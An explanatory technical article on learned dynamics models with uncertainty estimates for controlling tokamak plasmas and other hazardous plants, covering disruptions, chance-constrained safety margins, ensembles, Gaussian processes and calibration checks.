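# Learned dynamics models with uncertainty estimates in the control of fusion reactors and other hazardous plants, and what happens when the estimates are wrong

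## Why plants are controlled with learned models, and why their uncertainty matters

A learned dynamics model is a computer model that predicts how a physical plant will respond to a control action, based largely on records of the plant's past behaviour. The plant may be a chemical reactor, a fission power station, a large cooling system or the plasma inside a fusion reactor. Many of these models give a spread of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, instead of a single forecast. A controller can use the spread to set how close to a dangerous limit it runs the plant. If the spread is too narrow, the controller will run the plant closer to the limit than it should.

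Fusion is the main case here because it combines a plant that is hard to simulate with limits that are expensive to cross.

### The tokamak and its limits

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. In a hot and dense enough plasma, light nuclei fuse and release energy. The plasma carries an electric current, several million amperes in the largest machines, and the magnetic field from this current helps confine the plasma.

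Today's tokamaks mostly run in short experiments called shots. A typical shot on DIII-D, which General Atomics has operated in San Diego since 1986, lasts six to eight seconds (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks*). The operators build up the current over about a second, hold it for several seconds (the flat top) and bring it down over about another second (the ramp-down).

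Operators steer the plasma with a handful of actuators. Magnetic coils drive the current and set the plasma's position and shape. Radio waves heat the plasma, as do beams of fast neutral atoms, which can cross the magnetic field because they have no charge. Valves let in gas, and some machines also fire in frozen pellets of fuel. Artigues, Chirtel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Fusion Energy*, a white paper from a research programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, that actuators are often slower than the disturbances they have to suppress. Most sensors sit at the edge of the plasma, so the control system has to infer conditions in the interior. With slow actuators and incomplete measurements, a controller needs a model to predict problems early enough to act.

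Three limits matter most in what follows. The first is on pressure. Physicists express it as the normalised pressure,

β_N = β · a · B / I_p,

where β is the plasma pressure as a percentage of the magnetic pressure, a is the plasma's minor radius in metres (half the thickness of the ring), B is the magnetic field in tesla and I_p is the plasma current in millions of amperes. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so operators want β_N high, but above some value the plasma deforms and loses its confinement.

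The density limit usually appears as the Greenwald fraction,

f_GW = n · π · a² / I_p,

with the density n in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. A value of 1 marks the approximate limit. Since the current is in the denominator, an operator who cuts the current quickly pushes the fraction up unless the density falls just as fast, and it often does not. Shutting a plasma down can therefore be riskier than running it.

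Vertical stability is the third. Operators stretch the plasma's cross-section vertically because a tall plasma performs better. But a tall plasma also tends to drift up or down, faster and faster, and will hit the wall unless the coils keep pushing it back.

None of these limits is sharp. In a survey of disruptions at the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England that closed in 2023, Gerasimov (2020) found that the density beforehand ranged from 4% to 161% of the Greenwald limit. A plasma can therefore disrupt well below that limit, or keep running for a time above it.

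### What a disruption costs

A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma. Its heat escapes to the wall within milliseconds, then its current decays and releases its magnetic energy. The collapse puts large forces on the metal structure and can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, forming beams of several million amperes, according to *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026).

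Small tokamaks routinely survive a loss of plasma control, but larger ones have more energy to release. Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026), in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, simulated a vertical loss of control in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, at its full current of 15 million amperes. They found that 637 megajoules of magnetic energy reached the wall, about the energy of 150 kilograms of TNT. The main faces of the tungsten wall melted only marginally, but some exposed panel edges melted for tens of milliseconds. The simulated plasma held only 25 megajoules of heat, whereas ITER's should hold about 350 at full performance, so we can learn little from this simulation about the heat pulse from a full-performance plasma.

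Damage from disruptions also accumulates. ITER's planners keep a "disruption budget", in which each disruption uses up part of what the machine can take. Lehnen (2016), in *Plasma disruption management in ITER*, put the tolerable rate at high current and energy at around 1% of shots. JET's rate was much higher, though it fell from often above 20% in the early 1990s to 6% in 2005–2007 (de Vries, Johnson and Segui, 2014). JET's years of operating experience did not fully carry over when a metal wall replaced its carbon one, and unintended disruptions then averaged 16.1% up to 2016, as Gerasimov reports.

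A power plant must also limit disruptions for commercial reasons. Maris, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of disruptions on the economics of a tokamak power plant*, modelled how disruptions and the recovery time after them raise the price of electricity, and derived upper limits on the disruption rate a plant could tolerate. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which plans to run a power plant called ARC in the early 2030s, aims for no disruptions but is designing for one a day. Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues (2026), in *ARC disruption physics and strategy*, say this depends on the protection system softening nearly all of them, for instance by injecting gas that radiates the energy away evenly. The system needs warning to do this, and *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) puts the useful minimum at 50 to 100 milliseconds.

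The risk of a disruption can climb quickly as the current rises. In JET's "baseline" scenario, which used a high current to get good confinement, the share of shots that disrupted went from about 20% to about 50% when the team raised the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes. These figures come from *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025). TCV is a smaller tokamak in Lausanne.

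Sozzi, Alessi and colleagues, in *Termination of discharges in high performance scenarios in JET*, counted 390 baseline shots that reached the flat top in 2019–20. Of these, 32% disrupted, most of them during the ramp-down. The disruption rate rose between 3.5 and 4 million amperes of plasma current, where the team expected the most fusion power.

The jump cannot be attributed to current alone, because the team also raised the magnetic field and the heating beams did not always perform as intended. Only 11 of the shots ran above 3.6 million amperes. JET's protection system also triggered some of the disruptions by injecting gas when readings looked dangerous, and nobody can tell which of those plasmas would otherwise have survived. The figures still show that a modest step towards higher performance can take a plant into conditions where its past record is a poor guide.

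### Why simulators and trial and error fall short

Simulating a plasma from first principles, the obvious alternative to learning from data, is too slow for a controller that may have to decide within milliseconds. Physicists know the basic equations, but the relevant processes range from the motion of single electrons to the behaviour of the whole machine. Artigues and colleagues report that reproducing one plasma this way takes the largest supercomputers days or weeks.

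Faster simulators exist, but they get their speed by making assumptions. Some need outside information, such as an estimate of the density at the plasma's edge. During a ramp-down, many quantities change drastically at once, and simulators typically have to assume when the plasma will leave its high-confinement state, which is one of the things an operator most wants to know.

JET's last attempts at the baseline scenario show what can go wrong under such an assumption. *Development of high-current baseline scenario for high deuterium–tritium fusion performance at JET* (Garzotti, Frigione and colleagues, 2025) describes a plasma that ran steadily for five seconds in deuterium. Before the switch to the deuterium–tritium mixture, which produces substantial fusion power, modellers accurately predicted the peak output, which reached 8.3 megawatts in the best shot. But no deuterium–tritium shot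 lasted more than about three seconds, because the density kept climbing and the plasma radiated away more and more of its heat until it collapsed.

The simulation could not have predicted this, because no fast model of the plasma's edge was available and the modellers had based the edge density on earlier behaviour. They calculated error bars for the forecast by varying the assumed heat conductivity at the edge by 30% either way, but they did not vary the edge density, which was the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

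A learning algorithm that needs thousands of failures to improve cannot get them from a plant like JET. JET had 14 baseline shots in deuterium–tritium, and all the heating and fuelling systems worked as requested in only seven of them. At 3.8 and 4 million amperes, losses of heating power led to disruptions, and the team abandoned those currents because it considered the disruptions too dangerous for the machine.

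A learned model is fitted to records of past failures and successes, and it runs quickly. Wang and colleagues trained one that combines simple physics equations with neural networks and simulates about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on a single graphics processor. They note a similar, long-standing practice in aviation, where flight simulators and flight control rely mainly on aerodynamic models fitted to flight tests and much less on computed airflow.

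A model fitted to old shots has data only from the conditions of those shots. Wang and colleagues argue that it need not extrapolate far, since new machines will raise their performance in small steps and engineers can retrain the model after each one. This is reasonable, and probably the only workable plan for a new machine, but JET's experience raises some doubt about it. The disruption rate there more than doubled when the current was raised by 15%, and a change of fuel at the same current led to behaviour not seen in the deuterium shots.

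### What the model predicts

In its simplest form, a dynamics model takes the plant's current state s_t and the control action a_t and predicts the next state s_{t+1}. Char and colleagues' model of DIII-D uses 25-millisecond steps. Its state consists of 17 single numbers, including β_N, and six profiles of quantities such as temperature across the plasma. Each action consists of 21 actuator settings. The data came from 7,884 past shots.

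Such a model can return either a single value for each quantity or a predictive distribution, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which assigns probabilities to the possible values. The distribution is often normal, with a mean (the best guess) and a standard deviation σ (the typical size of the error). The model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time.

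The spread has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the plant that the model can't predict from its inputs, such as turbulence, sensor noise, or a valve that opens slightly differently each time. More data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it. A model trained on a thousand plasmas at moderate pressure and five at high pressure should give much more uncertain predictions for the next high-pressure plasma. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models separately and measure how much their predictions differ.

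A controller can only deal with randomness in the plant by keeping a safety margin. Where the uncertainty comes from ignorance, operators also have a reason to collect data, or to avoid those conditions until they have. Optimizing for performance tends to push the plant toward the conditions with the least data, because operators have seldom dared to run it there.

The model predicts several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout. With steps of 25 milliseconds, a rollout of five seconds of plasma behavior takes 200 steps. Drawing a random value from the predictive distribution at each step, and repeating the rollout many times, produces a set of possible trajectories. An error early in a rollout becomes part of the input to every later step.

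### Planning during the shot or before it

A controller can use these rollouts while the plant runs. In model predictive control, it compares several possible sequences of actions over a short horizon, picks the best, carries out only the first action, then measures the plant again and revises the plan. It can also stay further from a limit when the predictions are more uncertain. The search must be fast and reliable because it has to finish before the next action is due. Artigues and colleagues identify this as the current obstacle for physics-based models in fusion, because they are too slow, too inaccurate or too fragile, and the software sometimes crashes during the search.

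The other way is to search beforehand. Engineers use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm practises on shots simulated by the learned model and is rewarded for good outcomes and penalised for bad ones. This produces a policy, a function from measurements to actions, which is usually a neural network and quick to evaluate. In the simplest case the policy depends only on time, so it is a fixed schedule. Wang and colleagues chose such schedules for their ramp-downs, arguing that safety-critical machines can adopt offline design more readily than a learning system in live control. Engineers can examine a schedule before the shot, but it cannot respond if a heating beam fails halfway through. Wang and colleagues suggest real-time adjustments, or a library of schedules, as later steps.

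An online planner can use the model's uncertainty to recompute its margin at every step. Offline training uses the uncertainty to vary the simulated shots on which the policy is trained, and how cautious the policy is gets fixed when training ends. If the simulated shots varied too little, that mistake affects every shot the policy later controls.

Both methods are also exposed to a problem that Artigues and colleagues describe in the design of fusion devices. An optimiser looks for whatever a fast approximate model scores highest, and some options score highly only because the model is wrong about them. The resulting designs can look better than they are. A model that misses some helpful piece of physics can also lead designers to discard a good option. The same argument applies to control, because a controller that searches a learned model for the best action is also an optimiser.

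### A controller below a pressure limit

Suppose a controller wants β_N as high as possible but below a limit of 3.0. It cannot hit its target exactly, and the true error has a standard deviation of 0.10. Ruling out every conceivable crossing would mean running at a uselessly low pressure, so the operators accept a 5% chance. (Wang and colleagues used the same threshold, for the same reason: avoiding the limits in every simulated case would have made their ramp-downs too slow and cautious.) This is a chance constraint. For normally distributed errors it means that the controller must aim 1.645 standard deviations below the limit:

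target = 3.0 − 1.645 · σ.

That distance is the safety margin, and the controller has to compute it from the model's estimate of σ because the true value is unavailable.

| Reported σ | Target β_N | Actual chance of crossing the limit | Fusion power compared with a correct σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (too small) | 2.92 | 21% | 6% more |
| 0.10 (correct) | 2.84 | 5% | – |
| 0.20 (too large) | 2.67 | 0.05% | 11% less |

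The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any limit of this kind. If the model's σ is half the true value, the controller gains 6% in power but crosses the limit four times as often as its operators agreed to. The error doesn't show up in the controller's own calculation, which still puts the risk at 5%. If σ is twice the true value, the controller is very safe but gives up a ninth of its output, which could determine whether a power plant is profitable.

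Overconfidence multiplies the risk by more when the target is stricter. If the operators allow a 1% chance of crossing the limit, close to the disruption rate that Lehnen gives for ITER, the margin becomes 2.33 standard deviations. If the model's σ is half the true value, the plant then crosses the limit about 12% of the time, twelve times the agreed risk.

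## Building a model that reports its own uncertainty

A controller's safety margin depends on its model's uncertainty estimate, σ, which depends heavily on how engineers built the model. Most learned models of plasma dynamics are neural networks, often combined into an ensemble. The main alternatives are Gaussian processes and physics equations with random parameters.

### A network with two outputs

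An ordinary neural network returns one number for each quantity it predicts. To get a predictive distribution, engineers add a second output. For an input x, which combines the plant's state with the control action, the network then returns the mean μ(x) and the variance σ²(x) of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible under its predictions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, derives the corresponding loss by multiplying the Gaussian densities of all the data points, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign. Without its constant, this Gaussian negative log-likelihood is

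L = ½ Σᵢ [ log σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / σ²(xᵢ) ],

where yᵢ is the outcome that followed input xᵢ. The logarithm grows with the variance, so a network cannot lower its loss by making every prediction vague. The other term grows when the errors are large compared with the predicted variance. On average the loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error.

This loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The average loss per prediction rises by 0.81 if the model's σ is half the true value, but by only 0.32 if it is twice the true value. This asymmetry should suit a hazardous plant, but the model learns σ only from its errors on the training data, which may be much smaller than its errors on the next shot.

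Networks usually output log σ² instead of σ², since any value of the logarithm gives a positive variance. Char and colleagues found that training was unstable unless they also kept the log variance between soft bounds, which are learned with the network's other parameters. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method, partly to stop any single network from becoming overconfident.

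A plasma model that predicts a complete Gaussian over its outputs needs a covariance matrix, which records how the errors vary together. For the 37 state variables in Char and colleagues' model, that matrix has 703 distinct entries, and the network would have to produce a valid matrix for every input. Engineers usually keep only the variances on the diagonal, 37 in this case. *Methods for Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification and Understanding its Utility* (Chung, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, describes this as the common design in reinforcement learning with learned models. The design assumes that errors in different variables are independent once the input is known, which is doubtful in a plasma, where pressure is the product of density and temperature.

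A Gaussian also has a single peak, so if a plasma could either stay in its high-confinement state or fall out of it, the network can only put its mean between the two outcomes and widen σ to cover both.

### Training the mean first

Training the mean and variance together can produce a poor fit. The loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so data points with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a network can fit some region badly at the start, raise the variance there to compensate, and then learn very little from that region. On a simple sine curve, a network trained on squared error alone found the right shape in reasonable time, while the same network trained on the Gaussian loss settled on a poor fit.

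The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which engineers hold the variance constant while the network learns the mean, then train both (*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, 2023). The constant variance makes all errors count equally. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) goes further and recommends never updating the mean and variance at the same time.

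In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a newer DIII-D model in two stages on about 18,000 shots. They first trained the network on squared error, then froze everything except the variance output and trained that on the Gaussian loss. With this method, the predictions explained more of the variation in the data than before.

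The more dangerous problem is that the variance can collapse, whatever the order of training. A large network can fit its training data almost exactly, including the noise, so the errors approach zero and the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting the variance on data not used to fit the mean, where the errors are of realistic size. They also found that many of the older joint methods did well if they were trained until the mean converged and the variance was then corrected using held-out data. They mostly did not see the stuck training that others had reported. These results suggest that using separate data for the variance matters more than the order of training.

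Freezing the network also has a drawback, because the network may have discarded information that affects only the scatter while it was learning the mean. An ageing heating beam, for example, might deliver the same power on average but less reliably. Jordahn and colleagues therefore feed the variance output from the network's intermediate layers, which retain more of the input. Sonker and colleagues feed theirs from the last layer only, and they mention no separate data for the second stage. They stop training early when validation performance no longer improves, which limits the collapse but may not prevent it.

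Char and colleagues trained one network on DIII-D data to predict the mean and variance together, and another on squared error alone. The second network had about 20% less squared error on the training shots but 6% more on the test shots. They suspect that the Gaussian output discouraged the first network from memorising its training data.

### Ensembles and the variance split

A single network has no second opinion to compare itself with, so engineers often train several. The members start from different random weights, and some teams also give each member its own random resample of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, write the combined prediction of M networks as an equal mixture of their Gaussians:

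p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ N(y; μₘ(x), σₘ²(x)).

The variance of this mixture splits exactly into two parts,

Var(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²,

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The first sum is the average predicted variance and the other is the disagreement between members. Suppose four networks predict a β_N of 2.78, 2.82, 2.86 and 2.90, each with a σ of 0.08. The average variance is 0.0064 and the disagreement is 0.0020, so the total is 0.0084 and the combined σ is about 0.092.

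Researchers usually interpret the average predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Several dispute this interpretation, though not the arithmetic.

Chung's objection starts from the test problems. The main experiments in the 2018 paper that popularised these ensembles for control, and in several papers that followed it, used simulated environments with no randomness, so the aleatoric part should have been zero. Yet the variance output was useful, and some of the later methods used it to detect when a policy was leaving the region covered by the data.

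Chung reproduced the effect with a noise-free cosine curve and 100 data points, most of them near one end. A single network gave narrow distributions where the data were dense and wide ones where they were sparse. Chung suggests that the network was too small and too smooth to pass through every point, so its variance output included the fitting error as if it were noise. The variance output can therefore reflect uncertainty from a lack of data, but it may not do so reliably, because the loss does not constrain σ where there are no data.

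Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain how the mixing happens. If f(x) is the true average outcome and σ₀² the true noise, the expected squared error of a prediction μ(x) is

σ₀²(x) + (μ(x) − f(x))².

The variance output learns the whole expected squared error around the predicted mean, so any systematic error in the mean counts as noise. An experiment with an ensemble on artificial data demonstrated this in a region with almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. All the members smoothed over the curve in much the same way, so their predicted variance was far too high while their disagreement stayed low. The model needed more data, but the usual reading of high predicted variance and low disagreement is that more data cannot help.

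*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews similar evidence from classifiers. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although only the latter should detect them. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines a version of the split that uses entropy instead of variance. It cites findings that the epistemic part can shrink as models grow, even where data are still missing, so larger networks may make the problem worse. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) report in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that researchers also disagree on the definitions. They have released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known answers for testing such methods.

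Frauenknecht and colleagues defend a more practical use of disagreement between networks. In their example, disagreement was high where the model was wrong, and they cut off simulated trajectories when it passed a threshold. They assume that the networks are flexible enough and share no bias where they agree, but Jiménez and colleagues give an example where that assumption fails. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

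The split hardly matters for the safety margin, because a controller can use the total variance, but it does matter when operators have to decide whether more data would help.

### The DIII-D and HL-3 networks

Char and colleagues' model of DIII-D is an ensemble of four networks with Gaussian outputs, all trained on the same shots. Each network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so its predictions can depend on earlier parts of the shot as well as the latest measurements. At every step, the network takes the current state and the actuator settings for the current and next steps, and predicts how the state will change.

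Each of the six profiles consists of 33 values between the centre of the plasma and its edge, 198 in all. Char and colleagues compressed them with principal component analysis, which finds a few basic shapes whose weighted sums approximate most of the recorded profiles. They kept four shapes each for electron temperature, ion temperature, density and rotation, and two each for the pressure and the safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines twist. That left 20 weights to predict. Sonker and colleagues compressed their profiles in nearly the same way and kept more than 99% of the variance. But the model's σ applies only to the weights, so the predictive distribution gives no probability to a feature that the chosen shapes cannot form.

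Char and colleagues tested the model on the most recent 5% of the shots, roughly 390 of them. A random selection would have made the test too easy, because shots from the same day resemble each other and upgrades change the machine over the years. In the hardest test, the model received only the first state of a shot and the actuator record, and had to predict everything else from its own earlier predictions. In the example they show, the model followed the trends of most variables well.

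For a numerical score they used the explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(y − ŷ) / Var(y),

where y is the actual change since the start of the prediction and ŷ the predicted change. A perfect model scores 1. The score started low and rose as the predictions reached further ahead, which sounds better than it is. The plasma drifts away from its starting point over time, so the denominator grows and even a mediocre prediction explains more of the change. A constant offset does not lower the score at all. In the earlier example of a controller below a β_N limit of 3.0, an offset of 0.1 would use up more than half of the safety margin.

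A network without memory had 20% higher squared error one step ahead. Char and colleagues also tried removing the Gaussian spread, so that the only uncertainty came from switching at random between the four members' means. The resulting intervals were far too narrow. When they sampled from the Gaussians as well, the short-term intervals were about right.

This finding bears on another tokamak model, which has an ensemble but no variance output. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it for HL-3, a machine at the Southwestern Institute of Physics in China, and describe it in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*. It runs in one-millisecond steps because it is meant to train a policy that sets the voltages of 17 magnetic coils. It takes the last 30 milliseconds of 44 signals and predicts the plasma current, six measures of shape and position, and 18 coil currents. The data came from 832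 shots.

Predicting even half a second ahead takes 500 of these short steps, so small errors can build up. To reduce this buildup, Wu and colleagues used scheduled sampling, in which the network receives real measurements as input early in training and its own predictions gradually replace them over 300 passes through the data. Together with an ensemble of five networks and two other techniques, this reduced the average error by at least 58.8% compared with a standard network.

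The model's only measure of uncertainty is the spread between its five members. The training loss also includes a learned number c_v for each variable v. It divides the variable's error by 2c_v² and adds log(1 + c_v²). This is much like the Gaussian loss with a constant variance for each variable, which makes c_v close to an error bar, but Wu and colleagues use it only to balance the 25 variables during training.

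Wu and colleagues also tested extrapolation. They trained a model on plasma currents of 300,000 to 600,000 amperes, and its predictions for shots at 700,000 were off by 152,600 amperes and never reached the full current. Adding two or four shots at the higher current to the training data reduced the error by about 90%. That supports the plan of raising performance in small steps and retraining after each one, but the first shot at each new level would still rely on a model trained only at lower levels, as the inaccurate one was. The paper reports average error and R², which do not show whether the spread between ensemble members would have given any warning.

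### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Engineers begin by choosing a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the plant's responses at two inputs should be related. It is usually large for similar inputs and falls towards zero as they become less alike. Given n past inputs with outcomes y and a noise variance σₙ², the mean and variance of the response at a new input x* follow directly:

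m(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k*

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, k* holds those between the new input and each past one, and I is the identity matrix. The formulas assume an average response of zero before any data. The mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The variance is the kernel's full value at x*, reduced by however much the data constrain the response there. With an ordinary kernel, the variance returns to its full value far from all data, so the model's uncertainty is high in unfamiliar conditions, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. The variance of a new measurement is v(x*) + σₙ².

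Once the kernel is fixed, the error bar depends on where the past inputs lie and not on how well the model fits there, because the outcomes y do not appear in the formula for the variance. Outcomes affect the error bar only indirectly, when engineers use them to tune the kernel's parameters.

The most important of these parameters is the length scale ℓ, the distance over which the response changes noticeably. With the common kernel s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, and a single noise-free data point, the standard deviation one length scale from that point should be 0.80 s. If tuning sets ℓ to twice its correct value, the model reports 0.47 s. This mistake is more likely when a plasma responds smoothly over most of its range and abruptly near a limit, because the model has to use one length scale for both.

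In *Machine-learning surrogate models for nonlinear energetic-particle transport predictions in ITER* (2026), Ghai, Spong and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. They gave each input its own length scale so the data could determine which inputs matter, and linked their two outputs through a shared covariance.

Large tokamak models use neural networks mainly because exact Gaussian processes need too much memory and computing time. For n data points, an exact Gaussian process has to store and factorise an n × n matrix, and the factorisation time grows with n³. This was manageable for Ghai and colleagues, who had about 9,000 data points. The HL-3 records contain 1.8 million time steps, so the matrix alone would occupy about 27 terabytes, and factorising it would take some eight million times as long as for Ghai's data. Approximations need less memory and time but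 lose some accuracy. Chung considers the computation needed to draw simulated trajectories an even bigger obstacle, since training a policy can require millions or billions of model predictions.

### Physics equations with random parameters

Engineers can also start from known physics and decide for themselves what is uncertain. Chung's thesis contains a simple simulator that shows how this could work. Leaving out a term for momentum, its equations for the plasma's stored energy E are

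dE/dt = P − E/τ_E, with τ_E = C · I^0.95 · B^0.15 · P^−0.69,

where P is the heating power, I the plasma current, B the magnetic field and τ_E the time over which the plasma loses its energy. β_N is proportional to aBE/I, with a the minor radius.

Chung kept the constant C fixed. To represent uncertainty, an engineer could draw C from a distribution at the start of each simulated shot and add a small random disturbance to the energy at each step. In a steady plasma E equals P·τ_E, so β_N is proportional to C · P^0.31. A 10% uncertainty in C therefore gives a 10% uncertainty in β_N, or about 0.28 at the earlier example's target of 2.84. Because C stays the same throughout the shot, the resulting errors persist from step to step, unlike the new noise that a network adds at each step. Wang and colleagues used random parameters in their ramp-down model for TCV.

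This method needs little data, and it can make predictions beyond past conditions wherever the equations still hold. Its weakness is that the spread reflects only the quantities the modeller thought to vary and the ranges they chose. The forecast for JET's deuterium–tritium shots failed this way because its error bars left out uncertainty in the edge density.

### Two methods, two error bars

Ghai and colleagues' study allows a rare comparison of error bars from two methods on the same fusion problem. They wanted a fast substitute for a simulation of how waves in the ITER plasma drive out energetic particles that would otherwise help heat the plasma. The substitute predicts the flow of particles at a given moment rather than the plasma's next state, so it is not a dynamics model, but the methods for estimating uncertainty are the same.

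One study trained a Gaussian process and a neural network on 16 profiles from two simulations and tested them on four others. The network's uncertainty estimate came from dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the neurons. With dropout left on during prediction, repeated predictions for the same input differ, and their standard deviation serves as the error bar.

The Gaussian process and the network were about equally accurate on the test profiles, with R² values of 0.979 and 0.982 on beam particles and 0.974 and 0.975 on the alpha particles that fusion produces. The Gaussian process gave nearly the same uncertainty to every profile, while the network's uncertainty differed clearly between the early and late stages of the simulation.

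The formula for the variance probably explains this. If the profiles cover similar ranges of inputs, a Gaussian process gives them similar uncertainties, even if some are harder to predict. Some were harder, and the training profiles with unusually large errors came from the early stage of one simulation. That is evidence against uniform error bars, but it doesn't show that the network's error bars were right. Ghai and colleagues did not report how often either model's intervals contained the true value, and the network's were generally narrower. The two models also differed somewhat in their inputs. The study does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error bars, so a good fit is no evidence that a model's σ is reliable enough to set a safety margin.

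| Construction | What it can represent | What it cannot represent in its usual form |
|---|---|---|
| One network with Gaussian outputs | Scatter that changes with the state and the action | Linked errors between variables; two distinct outcomes; ignorance, except by accident |
| Ensemble of single-value networks (HL-3) | Disagreement caused by random training and, with resampling, by limited data | Randomness in the plant; errors that all members share |
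| Ensemble of Gaussian networks (DIII-D) | Scatter and disagreement together | Low confidence where all members make the same mistake, unless σ happens to absorb it; a clean split between noise and ignorance |
| Gaussian process | Uncertainty that grows away from the data | Noise that varies with the state; sudden changes that the kernel rules out; millions of data points without approximation |
| Physics equations with random parameters | Errors that last a whole shot; new conditions, where the equations still hold | Effects missing from the equations; parameters that nobody varied |

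## Checking and correcting the uncertainty of one predicted quantity

Engineers can test a model's error bars on shots that they kept out of its training. They compute a 90% interval for each outcome and count how many outcomes fall inside. If far fewer than 90% do, the intervals are too narrow, and engineers can use held-back data to correct them. But the test averages over all the shots, so a model can pass it even if its intervals are much too narrow in the few cases near a limit.

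### Counting outcomes against quantiles

The formal definition uses quantiles. The p-quantile of a predictive distribution, Q_p(x), is the value that the outcome will stay at or below with probability p, according to the model. For a normal distribution the 95% quantile is μ + 1.645σ. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if

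P(Y ≤ Q_p(X)) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where X is the input and Y the outcome. So 95% of outcomes should lie below their predicted 95% quantiles, half below their predicted medians, and so on. A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

Checking quantiles is stricter than checking intervals, which matters when a plant has a limit on one side. Suppose 90% of β_N values fall inside their 90% intervals, but every miss is on the high side. The intervals pass the test, yet β_N exceeds the upper end 10% of the time, twice as often as the model predicts.

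To measure calibration, engineers take a set of levels p₁ to p_m and find the fraction p̂(pⱼ) of test outcomes at or below each predicted quantile. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

ECE = (1/m) Σⱼ |p̂(pⱼ) − pⱼ|.

Chung uses 99 levels, from 1% to 99%. An unbiased model with Gaussian errors scores about 0.10 whether its σ is half or twice the true value, so the score alone does not distinguish a dangerously overconfident model from an overly cautious one.

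Suppose 780 of 1,000 test outcomes fall inside a model's 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 predicted standard deviations either side of the mean. If the errors are Gaussian, 78% of them lie within 1.227 true standard deviations, so the true standard deviation is 1.645/1.227, or about 1.34, times the predicted one. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by 1.34 then raises the average coverage to 90%.

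If the 1,000 outcomes were independent, chance would rarely move a calibrated model's count more than about 20 away from 900, so a count of 780 would be conclusive evidence of miscalibration. But with 25-millisecond steps, 1,000 consecutive predictions cover only 25 seconds of plasma, or about four DIII-D shots. Errors within a shot tend to be similar, so the test may provide little more information than four independent cases.

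### Sharpness and scoring rules

A useless model can be perfectly calibrated. Chung's example is a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 60% of days. An equivalent tokamak model would ignore the state and the action and always predict the distribution of β_N over all past shots. Its 90% intervals would contain 90% of outcomes but be far too wide for a controller to use.

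Engineers therefore also measure sharpness, usually as the average σ or the average width of the 95% intervals. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, so a very sharp model can still be wrong. The usual aim is to make predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Chung takes this aim from the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery.

A proper scoring rule combines the two properties in one number. Its expected value is best when the predictive distribution is the true one. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, and so is the pinball loss, which scores a single predicted quantile q at level p:

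loss = p · (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) · (q − y) otherwise.

For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome is above the predicted value q, and 0.05 per unit when it is below. The average loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes lie below q.

Any proper score splits into two parts, calibration and sharpness, so two models with equal scores can have different faults. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue that calibration should take priority over sharpness in a model used for planning, because a miscalibrated model gives the planner wrong estimates of the average reward.

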